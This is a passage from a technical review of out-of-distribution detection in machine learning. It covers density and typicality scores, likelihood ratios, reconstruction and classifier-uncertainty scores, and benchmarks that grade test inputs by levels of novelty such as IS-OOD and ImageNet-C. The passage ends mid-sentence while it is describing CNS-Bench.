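A point can have a high density and still be unusual. One example comes from a Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so the density is highest at the centre, but samples almost never fall near it.

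Samples almost never land near the centre. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, close to √3072 ≈ 55.4. The density at that distance is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e¹⁵³⁶, but the volume is so much larger that it contains almost all the probability. If the centre stands for a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the model will practically never produce it.

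Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that something similar happens in trained models. A model of FashionMNIST gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, yet it never generated one. They proposed testing whether an input's density is close to the usual value, instead of whether it is high:

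1. Average −log p(x) over the training data. This estimates the distribution's entropy, H.
2. Average −log p(x) over the new inputs, which may be a batch or a single image, and take the absolute difference from H.
3. Draw many batches of the same size from held-out ID data and compute the same difference for each. Set the threshold at the value that 99% of them fall below.
4. Flag the new inputs if their difference exceeds the threshold.

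For the Gaussian above, the difference for a single input is ½|3072 − ‖x‖²|. If a typical sample gradually fades to grey, its vector shrinks towards the centre. The typicality score rises throughout, as it should, reaching 1,152 at half strength and 1,536 at the centre. Plain likelihood ranks these images in the opposite order, with the blank image as the most familiar.

But the test uses only the density, so it misses strange inputs whose density is typical. The vector (55.4, 0, 0, …, 0) has one coordinate 55 standard deviations from its mean and all the others at exactly zero. No sample would look like that, yet its typicality score is about 0. More generally, Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect a different distribution whose typical inputs all fall within the model's typical set.

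Barkley and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.870 for the typicality test on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but only 0.548 against CIFAR-100. With faces as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the test scored 0.634 and the diffusion likelihood scored 0.814. These scores come from different generative models, so only the large differences are informative. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves found that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models.

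### Cubes measured three ways

Even a perfect density model doesn't settle which of two inputs is more novel. The answer can depend on the units.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and the density of the side length x is 2x, so large cubes are more common. One inspector records side lengths, another the area of a face, and a third the volume. All three records contain the same information, since anyone can convert one into another. If z = f(x) is the converted measurement, the density becomes

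p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

because a conversion that spreads values apart lowers their density and one that squeezes them together raises it.

| Measurement | Density of a cube with a 0.2 m side | Density of a cube with a 0.8 m side | More novel by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length, x | 0.4 | 1.6 | Small cube |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Volume, x³ | 3.33 | 0.83 | Large cube |

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this can be done to almost any ranking. Take a distribution with positive density p and any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. There is then a reversible, continuous change of coordinates after which the density at every point x equals s(x). The construction changes only the last coordinate, x_D, which it replaces with

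∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt.

This stretches the axis where s is smaller than p and compresses it where s is larger. Typicality has the same weakness. When cubes are recorded by face area, they all have the same density, so every cube is perfectly typical.

Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't help. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if the transformed data form a standard Gaussian, as Glow is trained to make them, that doesn't determine which inputs end up near the centre.

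Le Lan and Dinh argue that this matters even though hardly anyone picks coordinates to fool a detector, because cameras, colour processing and resizing all transform images for reasons unrelated to novelty. In one picture they constructed, a few white pixels stand out from a nearly black background. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of colour values that their density equals that of the black ones, and a perfect density model would flag only a particular dark grey. Distances also depend on coordinates, but people who use a distance expect to have to choose one, whereas a density seems to require no choice.

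### Dividing by a background density

One fix is to score novelty by the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q(x) is a background density that represents where unfamiliar inputs might come from. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

In the cube example, if all side lengths are equally common in the background, then q(x) = 1. The small cube scores 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the large one 1/1.6 ≈ 0.63, whichever measurement the inspectors use. If all volumes are equally common instead, the background density in terms of side length is 3x². The scores become 0.3 and 1.2, so the large cube is now more novel. Using the ratio makes the ranking independent of the measurement, but the ranking still depends on which background is chosen.

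Scoring by plain likelihood already involves an implicit choice of OOD distribution. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detector if OOD data are uniformly distributed. This result depends on the coordinates used, since cubes with uniformly distributed side lengths don't have uniformly distributed volumes. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is the principled score, not a patch for likelihood. That seems right, because Bayes' rule uses the same ratio to compute the probability that an input is OOD.

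A score with a principled formula can still do badly if its background is poor. In Barkley and colleagues' comparison, one ratio score that uses altered training images as its background had an AUROC of 0.914 for separating CIFAR-10 from faces, but only 0.064 for separating it from house numbers.

A more accurate density can make detection worse. Li and colleagues show this with the two bell curves from an earlier section, where ID inputs centre on 0 and OOD inputs on 2. The true ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID data far to the left ranks inputs from smallest to largest. The likelihood ratio gives the same order, and its AUROC of about 0.92 is the best possible. The inaccurate model does better because its error happens to point away from the OOD data. If the OOD inputs centred on −2 instead, it would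 usually rank them as more familiar than the ID inputs.

### Likelihood in feature space

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that likelihood fails because it is computed in pixel coordinates, where brightness, colour and background dominate, and not because it is inherently flawed. They passed ImageNet pictures through an encoder, a network that outputs feature vectors, and trained a diffusion model to estimate the density of those vectors. The table gives the average AUROC over four OOD datasets for three encoders trained without labels.

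| Encoder | Likelihood of the features | k-th-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DINO | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Likelihood clearly can work, but replacing the encoder raised its AUROC by almost 0.3, while replacing likelihood with a simple distance changed the AUROC by no more than 0.03. With MAE features, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.89 on close-ups of textures and 0.41 on iNaturalist's plants, so the encoder also determines which kinds of input look unfamiliar.

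Even with good features, a model that fits the ID data better can be worse at detecting OOD data. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features actually vary. OOD detection improved steadily as the fit worsened.

### Rebuilding the input

A reconstruction score measures an input's novelty by the error a network makes when it compresses the input and then rebuilds it. The network is trained to rebuild the training data, so it should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly.

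van Tilborg and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space*, apply this to drug discovery. Chemists use machine learning to predict whether a molecule will act on some biological target, and they are most interested in molecules unlike those already tested, where the predictions are least reliable. The paper introduces a joint model that learns to predict a molecule's activity and to reconstruct the molecule. Its reconstruction-based score is called unfamiliarity.

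Chemists often write molecules as strings of symbols for atoms, bonds and rings, and a simple reconstruction score for such strings would work as follows:

1. An encoder turns the string into a feature vector.
2. One part of the network predicts activity from the vector, and another part, the decoder, uses the vector to rebuild the string.
3. At each position, the decoder gives a probability to the correct symbol.
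4. The novelty score is the average of −log(probability) over the string.

If the decoder gives every correct symbol a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.11. If it gives each one a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.69. Using a total instead of an average would make long molecules look novel just for being long.

Training the two tasks together should also reduce feature collapse, because the decoder needs details of the molecule that a classifier alone could discard.

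Across more than 30 bioactivity datasets, van Tilborg and colleagues found that unfamiliarity identified OOD molecules and reliably predicted how well the classifier performed. This link to performance makes the score useful for grading, because its size has a practical meaning. They also used the score to screen molecules for two kinases, enzymes that are common drug targets. Laboratory tests found seven compounds that were active at low micromolar concentrations and had limited similarity to the training molecules, so the screening can find useful molecules beyond familiar chemistry. The hit rate (the share of tested compounds that are active) at successive levels of unfamiliarity would be a better test of the score as a ranking.

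Reconstruction errors can also mislead. A plain grey square is easy to rebuild whether or not the training data contained one, while a familiar but cluttered photograph is hard. The errors are also less useful if the network compresses so little that it can copy any input, or so much that it blurs even its training data.

Results depend heavily on the method of reconstruction. In the results Barkley and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, a diffusion method that removes noise from the picture had an AUROC of 0.390, and another that fills in hidden parts had 0.992. The second method had only 0.557 against faces, and it needed about 10,000 passes through the network for each picture. DISC, described in an earlier section, is a vector of reconstruction errors, so it doesn't depend on a single one.

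The obvious ways of comparing two lists of numbers work poorly for molecules because they ignore which atoms are connected. *Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* describes PGR-MOOD, which compares both the bonds and the properties of the atoms. Rebuilding every candidate in a large drug library with a diffusion model would be slow, so PGR-MOOD also generates a list of prototype molecules that resemble the ID data and differ from OOD data.

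### Doubt between cats and dogs

Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty are cheaper, because they need only its usual outputs. The softmax score from the first section ignores the overall level of the logits. The energy score takes it into account:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ),

where zₖ is the logit for class k. Compare the keyboard from the first section with a photograph of a cat sitting beside a dog, which might produce high logits for both animals:

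| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Softmax score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 4, 1, 0 | 0.06 | −4.07 |
| Cat beside dog | 10, 9, 0 | 0.27 | −10.31 |

The softmax score ranks the familiar animals as more novel than the keyboard. Energy correctly ranks the keyboard as more novel, because its logits are low for every class. But training doesn't force strange objects to have low logits. If a keyboard produced a cat logit of 12, its energy would be about −12, and it would look more familiar than the animals.

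Ensembles give another kind of score. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions leaves the part that comes from disagreement. With two networks and two classes, cat and dog:

| Photograph | Cat probability, network 1 | Cat probability, network 2 | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
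|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Toy robot | 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Keyboard | 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 0 |

Disagreement among the networks can distinguish the blurred pet from the robot, which total uncertainty alone can't do. Neither score detects the keyboard as unfamiliar, because the networks learned the same misleading cue.

All these scores measure how hard it is to choose among the known classes, and that choice can be hard for a familiar input and easy for an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ID images. When the ID test images were all of this kind, the AUROC against new classes was only about 0.6. They also found that classifiers were no more uncertain about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet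 class, than about ID images. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, the softmax, energy, largest-logit and entropy scores on average accepted more than 60% of OOD images as ID at the usual 95% threshold.

They found the same in language. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI and more than 92% of those from QNLI, two other datasets. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and a good model should be able to answer its questions.

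### The objection of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong things. An uncertainty score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give, while a feature score, such as Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and they hold that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

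Their first argument against feature scores is that the features may not contain the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input. Their network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To measure how often this happens at scale, Li and colleagues built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features. A real detector never sees the OOD examples, so the oracle's result on held-out images estimates the best any feature score could do. They tested it on four ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets. On the harder datasets even the oracle made errors. They call these errors irreducible, which is a little strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

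The second part is that we can't know in advance which features a detector should use. Suppose that OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by 3 standard deviations in one feature, and that 99 other features vary randomly with the same distribution in both. Distance from the mean has an AUROC of about 0.97 when computed on the one relevant feature, but only about 0.67 when computed on all 100, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the difference.

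Li and colleagues tested this by compressing the features to 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and keeping whichever number worked best for each OOD dataset. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two vision transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions required the OOD data, and the choice didn't transfer to other datasets. With one transformer, the 32 directions that improved detection of new object classes made detection of textures and plants worse.

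They also examine several popular remedies:

- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of OOD pictures. It improved detection on most datasets but not on handwritten digits, and it cut accuracy on altered versions of the known classes by more than 10%.
- **An extra "unknown" class** works when new inputs resemble the examples used to train it. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its unknowns, recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.
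- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods** measure uncertainty about the model, which shrinks as ID data accumulate, although OOD inputs don't become any rarer. In an experiment on the final layer of a network, more training data made detection worse.

The last argument is the least general. Enough data can determine the weights of one final layer, but large networks that make the same predictions on every familiar input can still make different predictions on unfamiliar ones.

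### Better features, and an oracle that proves too much

The best empirical reply is that modern encoders learn from far more than the ID classes. Barkley and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to ID features from a frozen DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.864 with the small encoder to 0.970 with the large one. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID, it rose from 0.714 to 0.865 on SSB-hard and from 0.700 to 0.908 on NINCO. A more elaborate score based on a diffusion model gave nearly the same results with the large encoder, so the choice of score mattered less as the features improved.

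This shows that good detection doesn't require labels or examples of OOD inputs. It mostly avoids the objection about classifiers rather than refuting it, because an encoder trained on a huge and varied collection probably does represent how dogs differ from cats.

Li and colleagues had also tested scale. They acknowledge that it helps, but even the largest DINOv2 encoder left more than 5% irreducible error on new ImageNet-like classes, with a further gap between the best detector and the oracle. Rozumnyi and colleagues' collection of mislabelled ImageNet pictures is also evidence against relying on scale alone. At the 95% threshold, every supervised configuration they tested accepted most of the OOD images, and one of their encoders was a seven-billion-parameter version of DINOv3.

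*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports the objection with other data. Across 19 settings with images, documents and text, a classifier given labelled OOD examples separated OOD from ID data with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched its performance.

The same work also gives a reason to be careful with oracles, which can learn to separate any two groups, including two familiar ones. In one test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The supposedly OOD class was memos, but the network's training data included memos, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar. Its AUROC rose to 0.911 once Balachandran removed memos from training. Yet the oracle had separated memos from the other documents perfectly in the faulty test, so an oracle's success doesn't show that either group is novel. Part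 of the gap between a detector and an oracle exists because the oracle is trained on the specific difference being tested.

### What the objection means for ranking

Li and colleagues want a detector to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution, and object that feature distance and uncertainty scores measure the wrong thing. Someone grading novelty, however, may want to know how far the input is from the training data. Feature distance suits that purpose, provided that the features reflect the differences that matter. The objection is much more damaging to uncertainty scores, which measure doubt between known classes. These scores may still help rank inputs by difficulty, but a high score is poor evidence that an input is far from the training data.

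Missing information limits ranking as much as detection. Irrelevant features harm ranking more than detection, because the differences between levels of novelty are often smaller than the difference between ID and OOD. In the example with 100 features, if one input is 3 standard deviations away in the relevant feature and another is 4 away, distance ranks them correctly about 76% of the time using that feature alone, but only about 62% of the time using all 100.

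Developers who know which differences matter can address this. For example, if they are worried about a camera slowly losing focus, they can blur training pictures by increasing amounts and keep the features that change steadily with the blur. This selects features as the oracle did, but without using information no detector has. The resulting score would rank blurred pictures well, but Li and colleagues' failed transfers suggest it may not reliably rank new kinds of object.

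## Building test sets with ordered levels of novelty

A developer can test whether a score ranks blurred photographs correctly by blurring one photograph five times, a little more each time, and checking that the score keeps rising. The strength of the blur gives the reference ordering, the order the scores should follow. Most kinds of novelty can't be increased this directly. For new classes or unfamiliar text, researchers have to get the order from something else, such as the choice of datasets, the distances measured by another network, or the mistakes of the model they are testing. They then divide the test inputs into steps, called shift levels.

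### Near and far in OpenOOD

The coarsest ordering has two levels, near-OOD and far-OOD. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, Yang and colleagues classed a dataset as near-OOD if it differed from the ID data only in content, and as far-OOD if its style was also obviously different. For a classifier of handwritten digits, pictures of letters and clothing on similar backgrounds were near, while textures and photographs of objects and scenes were far.

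Under this rule, moving from near to far mostly adds a change in appearance, so a detector that measured only style could put the two groups in the right order.

OpenOOD version 1.5 sorted its ImageNet test datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well detectors did on them. As a result, iNaturalist's plants and the mixed photographs of OpenImage-O went from near-OOD in 2022 to far-OOD in 2023, even though the images were no more different from ImageNet than before.

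The CIFAR groups are still based on content, so a far group can turn out to be harder than a near one. Grouping the datasets by difficulty would have ruled this out. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues found that the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.80 on near-OOD images and 0.78 on far-OOD images, while the relative Mahalanobis score had 0.80 and 0.83. The far group was therefore slightly harder for the softmax baseline and easier for the relative Mahalanobis score.

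Each of their near groups also includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from a collection called Tiny Images, so a detector can't easily tell them apart by image quality. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes further by splitting closely related labels within a single dataset. For example, Dalmatians are ID, while Great Pyrenees, another dog breed, are OOD.

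### Adding more steps

Several benchmarks add levels at either end of the scale. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an "adjacent" level, closer than near, in which the same face may appear in the ID and OOD data with different expressions. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) adds a "farther" level for systems that locate objects in pictures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses near, far, extreme and synthetic groups to compare 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that share one architecture.

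For text, *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a toolkit for building text classifiers, takes four levels from the way the labels are organised:

1. **Close:** classes held out of training that belong to the same broad category as known classes.
2. **Mid:** held-out classes from other broad categories in the same dataset.
3. **Far:** sentences from a dataset about something else, such as banking questions for a home assistant.
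4. **Very far:** computer-generated gibberish.

Suppose a home assistant can set and check alarms. A request to cancel an alarm would be close, a request for music mid, a question about a lost bank card far, and meaningless text farther still. Few people would dispute this order, but the levels differ in more than degree. The close and mid requests change the topic, the far question also comes from a different source of sentences, and the last level removes meaning.

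In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measure the distances between datasets instead of relying on judgment. They use CLIP to turn the images into vectors and compute four distances between each OOD dataset and the ID data. Two compare the overall distributions of image vectors, one compares images with the average image vector of each ID class, and one compares images with the names of the ID classes. A clustering algorithm then sorts the OOD datasets into near, mid and far.

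The grouping depends on the ID data, as it should. Images of house numbers are in the mid group for a classifier trained on CIFAR but in the far group for one trained on Tiny ImageNet. The order of the datasets was similar across three sizes of CLIP encoder, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 for three of the four distances (1 means the same order). The distance based on class names was unstable, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier never use it alone.

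Whole datasets can't support many levels, however. With four or more groups, at least one always contained a single dataset, and the same procedure found only two groups for ImageNet. Images within a dataset also vary in novelty. Some Tiny ImageNet pictures closely resemble CIFAR-10's animals and others don't, but they all get the same level.

### How IS-OOD measures each picture

Long and colleagues built the IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD) benchmark to avoid drawing a line between ID and OOD. It uses ImageNet-1K as the ID data and takes its test pictures from the much larger ImageNet-21K. Each test picture gets two distances from the ID data, one for meaning and one for appearance.

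To separate the two, Long and colleagues use the fact that CLIP places a picture and a matching caption near each other in the same space. Pictures seldom come with labels for their style, but anyone can write captions that vary the subject and the style independently. The method has five steps:

1. Write a caption that combines an ImageNet-21K label with a phrase about style or image quality, such as "a sketch of a beagle".
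2. Write two variants, one that changes only the subject ("a sketch of a gasket") and one that changes only the style ("a blurry photo of a beagle").
3. Convert all three captions to CLIP vectors and multiply each vector by a square matrix W. Call the first half of the result the semantic half and the second half the covariate half.
4. Adjust W until the two halves separate subject from style.
5. Multiply the CLIP vectors of pictures by the same W.

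Write t for the original caption, s for the variant with a new subject and c for the variant with a new style. Let d be the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The training in step 4 reduces two quantities:

L_sem = d(t_sem, c_sem) − d(t_sem, s_sem) + α

L_cov = d(t_cov, s_cov) − d(t_cov, c_cov) + α

In the semantic half, the two beagle captions should be closer together than the two sketch captions, by a margin α. In the covariate half, the sketch captions should be the closer pair. A third term, ‖WᵀW − I‖², keeps W close to a rotation, so it rearranges the information in a CLIP vector without discarding any.

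Long and colleagues checked the split by assigning each picture the nearest class name, using either the whole CLIP vector or only half of it.

| Vector | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K | Accuracy on restyled pictures (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole CLIP vector | 70.1% | 64.8% |
| Semantic half | 67.5% | 66.8% |
| Covariate half | 7.3% | 0.8% |

The semantic half keeps nearly everything needed to recognise the subject, and it works slightly better than the whole vector on drawings and other restyled pictures. The covariate half is less cleanly separated. Its accuracy is above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so it still contains some information about the subject.

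The semantic distance of a test picture x from the ID pictures x′ is

D_sem(x) = min over x′ of d(x_sem, x′_sem),

and the covariate distance uses the other half in the same way. In practice, Long and colleagues take the tenth-nearest ID picture instead of the nearest. They divide each distance into eight levels, giving a grid of 64 cells. At low semantic levels the pictures show things like subspecies of known animals, and at high levels they show things like gaskets. As the covariate level rises, the pictures change from clear colour photographs centred on an object to synthetic, monochrome or low-resolution images.

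The grid holds about 11.6 million pictures, very unevenly spread. Its four corners contain:

| | Semantic level 1 | Semantic level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covariate level 1** | 472,201 | 898 |
| **Covariate level 8** | 0 | 38,703 |

Pictures that are far from ImageNet-1K in meaning also tend to be far from it in appearance, so a score may again reflect only style. Comparing semantic levels within one covariate level reduces this problem, although some combinations of levels have too few pictures to use.

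### What happens to AUROC across the grid

Long and colleagues tested eight scores on one ImageNet classifier. They used each cell in turn as the OOD data, measured the AUROC against ordinary ImageNet test images, and averaged the results over the covariate levels. They report that the AUROC for most scores was nearly 40% higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest.

The size of the increase varied widely between detection scores. A straight line fitted through the eight semantic levels rises by about 46 percentage points for the k-th-neighbour score, 39 for softmax and 25 for the Mahalanobis score. It rises by only 9 for GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and by 6 for RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features before scoring.

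The same pattern appears in a coarser comparison between the average AUROC over all of ImageNet-21K and the average over the cells with larger semantic shifts.

| Score | All of ImageNet-21K | Larger semantic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.741 | 0.849 |
| Softmax | 0.680 | 0.795 |
| k-th neighbour | 0.654 | 0.787 |
| GradNorm | 0.701 | 0.730 |
| RankFeat | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.523 | 0.589 |

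GradNorm does better than the softmax and k-th-neighbour scores on the whole collection but worse than both on the more distant pictures, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm and RankFeat may rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't represent.

Changes in appearance had a smaller effect, mostly in the opposite direction. Almost every score did slightly worse as the covariate level rose, probably because moderate changes in appearance make the subject harder to recognise. The best results came from pictures with a new subject and a familiar look.

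All of this depends on using CLIP to measure novelty. Long and colleagues argue that CLIP has learned from so much data that its features should be accurate for both ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K. That makes it a better measure than a network trained on the ID data alone, but not a neutral one. The levels are neighbour distances in a learned feature space, and so is the score that rose most steeply, though it uses a different network. Repeating the grid with an encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, would show how much of the order is specific to CLIP. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found agreement between three CLIP encoders, but this can't show whether other kinds of encoder would agree, because all three learned in the same way.

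Test designers also have to decide what counts as appearance. Long and colleagues include style, lighting and image processing, but treat beaches and snow as subjects because both are ImageNet-21K labels. Someone testing a wildlife camera might want to count snow as appearance.

### Syn-IS and the trouble with generated pictures

Real collections contain few familiar objects in very unfamiliar styles, so Long and colleagues generated some for their Syn-IS dataset. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style templates, including watercolour, pixel art and papercut, and sorted the resulting prompts into the same kind of 8 by 8 grid. An image generator then produced 5,000 pictures for each cell, 320,000 in all. Each picture's level comes from the distance between its prompt and the ImageNet pictures, so a picture that doesn't match its prompt can end up in the wrong cell.

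Most scores still improved as the subject became less familiar, but by a smaller amount. The fitted line for softmax rises by about 16 points instead of 39, because detectors did better at the low semantic levels than they had with real pictures. Long and colleagues conclude that generated pictures contain patterns a network can detect even when the subject and style are familiar.

This evidence is indirect because the levels for real pictures come from images and those for Syn-IS come from captions, so semantic level 1 may not be equally close in both. But the GradNorm results also suggest that generated pictures are unusual in ways nobody intended. GradNorm did much worse on Syn-IS, and Long and colleagues think this is because each prompt names one object, while many real photographs contain several. GradNorm tends to flag pictures for which the classifier spreads its probability over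 several classes, which it seldom does for a picture of a single object.

The trend also reversed for extreme styles. A larger change in appearance usually made detection harder with real pictures, but with Syn-IS it made detection easier for many scores, including ODIN, Mahalanobis and k-th neighbour. A slightly odd photograph may obscure an unfamiliar subject, whereas a papercut is so unlike a photograph that the style itself triggers the detector. Even when levels are correctly ordered by change in appearance, detection can therefore get harder over part of the scale and easier over another.

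### Levels based on one model's confidence

Galil and colleagues use the classifier under test to set the levels. Their OOD classes also come from ImageNet-21K, but they first remove the ImageNet-1K classes, broader and narrower versions of those classes, duplicates, and objects that usually appear together, such as pool balls and pool tables. For each remaining class, they select 200 pictures, using 150 to estimate how difficult the class is and 50 for the test.

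Let f be the classifier and κ its confidence score, such as the top softmax probability. The severity of an OOD class y is the average confidence over its estimation pictures E_y:

s(y | f, κ) = (1 / |E_y|) Σ κ(x | f), summed over x in E_y.

A class has high severity if the classifier is confident about it, since such a class is hard to tell apart from the known ones. Galil and colleagues sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes, the same as the number of ID classes, along the list. They take the windows at every tenth percentile from 0 to 100, which gives 11 levels.

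Suppose there are five OOD classes with average confidences of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the window holds two classes. Sliding it one class at a time gives four groups, with average severities of 0.25, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Higher levels mean smaller distances, so level 10 contains the classes to which the classifier assigns the highest confidence.

Galil and colleagues built such a test for each of 525 ImageNet classifiers. Detection worsened for every classifier as severity increased and was close to chance at level 10.

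This decline can't be evidence that the confidence score ranks inputs by novelty, because the score itself determined the levels. If the score only measured how blue a picture is, the procedure would sort the classes from least to most blue, and detection would again decline steadily across 11 levels because the held-out pictures come from the same classes. Using separate test pictures guards against chance fluctuations in the estimate, but the order of the levels still depends on the score.

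Galil and colleagues use levels to compare classifiers without favouring any of them, which a fixed set of hard pictures may fail to do. An earlier test, ImageNet-O, consists of pictures that fooled one network, ResNet-50. When they ran all 525 classifiers on it, ResNet-50 came last. They would rather test each classifier on the pictures that are hardest for it.

They also argue that results on different tests can still be compared at the extremes. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest classes, Z, than classifier B does on its own hardest classes, K. A must do at least as well on K as on Z, because Z is its hardest group. So

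AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K),

and A beats B on the same set of classes, K. A similar argument works for the easiest level. Neither covers the nine levels in between, and A might still lose to B on Z. The argument also assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence give the lowest AUROC, which is likely but not certain, because AUROC depends on more than the average.

When choosing a detector, scores at each level provide information that an average leaves out. The best version of CLIP outperformed 96% of the other models on average but fell below the median at level 10. Galil and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP compares pictures with text, and class names such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" are too similar. Switching from softmax to ODIN improved the best classifier's AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10.

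### Corruptions with a known strength

A photograph blurred twice as strongly is clearly further from the original, so no one has to judge the order. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged ImageNet pictures, applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. The full-spectrum version of OpenOOD v1.5 does not use the order of severity. It draws 10,000 pictures evenly from the 75 combinations and counts them all as ID.

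The order of severity levels is certain only for versions of the same picture. Brightening a photograph taken at night may make it look more like the training data, so a test should compare a brightened picture with its own original rather than with a different photograph at a lower severity. Severities also aren't comparable across types of corruption. Fog and noise both have a severity 3 because the designers of the test divided each scale into five levels.

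Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, address this second problem by measuring how much each distortion hurts human recognition. Their data come from an earlier experiment in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, with four participants for each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The score for a condition is

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u,

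where l_d and l_u are the average log-odds of a correct answer on distorted and undistorted pictures, and s_u is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. For example, suppose people are right 95% of the time on undistorted pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. A blur that lowers accuracy to 80% scores about −3.1, and a loss of contrast that lowers it to 50% scores about −5.9. The two distortions are now on one scale.

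A clustering model divided the conditions into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. The extreme group matched the conditions in which people did no better than guessing. The scale also seems to reflect human perception, because the kinds of mistake people made depended more on a condition's group than on its type of distortion.

### Have people rated novelty directly?

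This human scale measures how hard a picture is to recognise, not how novel it is. People recognise a pencil sketch of a beagle immediately, although it looks very different from a photograph. The scale also can't place images from a new class, because each image must have a correct answer among the 16 categories.

None of the ordered test sets in this section uses direct human ratings of novelty as its reference. People checked the NINCO images described earlier by hand, but only for whether an ID object was present.

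As Xu and colleagues point out, people have no fixed training set, so raters would judge what is unfamiliar to them rather than to the classifier. Researchers could instead show raters a sample of the training pictures and ask which of two new pictures is less like the sample. Unless the question specified subject or appearance, the answers would still mix the two. Disagreement between raters would be useful because it would identify the pairs that have no clear order.

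### Continuous changes made by generative models

Blur and noise are easy to control, but they don't resemble most real-world changes. Image generators can produce more realistic changes. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) generated one set of images that look like the ID data but show something else, and another set that look different but show similar things. This separates changes in content from changes in appearance, but doesn't order either by degree.

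Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, add the grading. Asking a generator for "a picture of a dog in heavy snow" gives snow or no snow, and often a different dog. They instead train a small add-on to the generator's weights for each combination of class and change, and multiply it by an adjustable number s:

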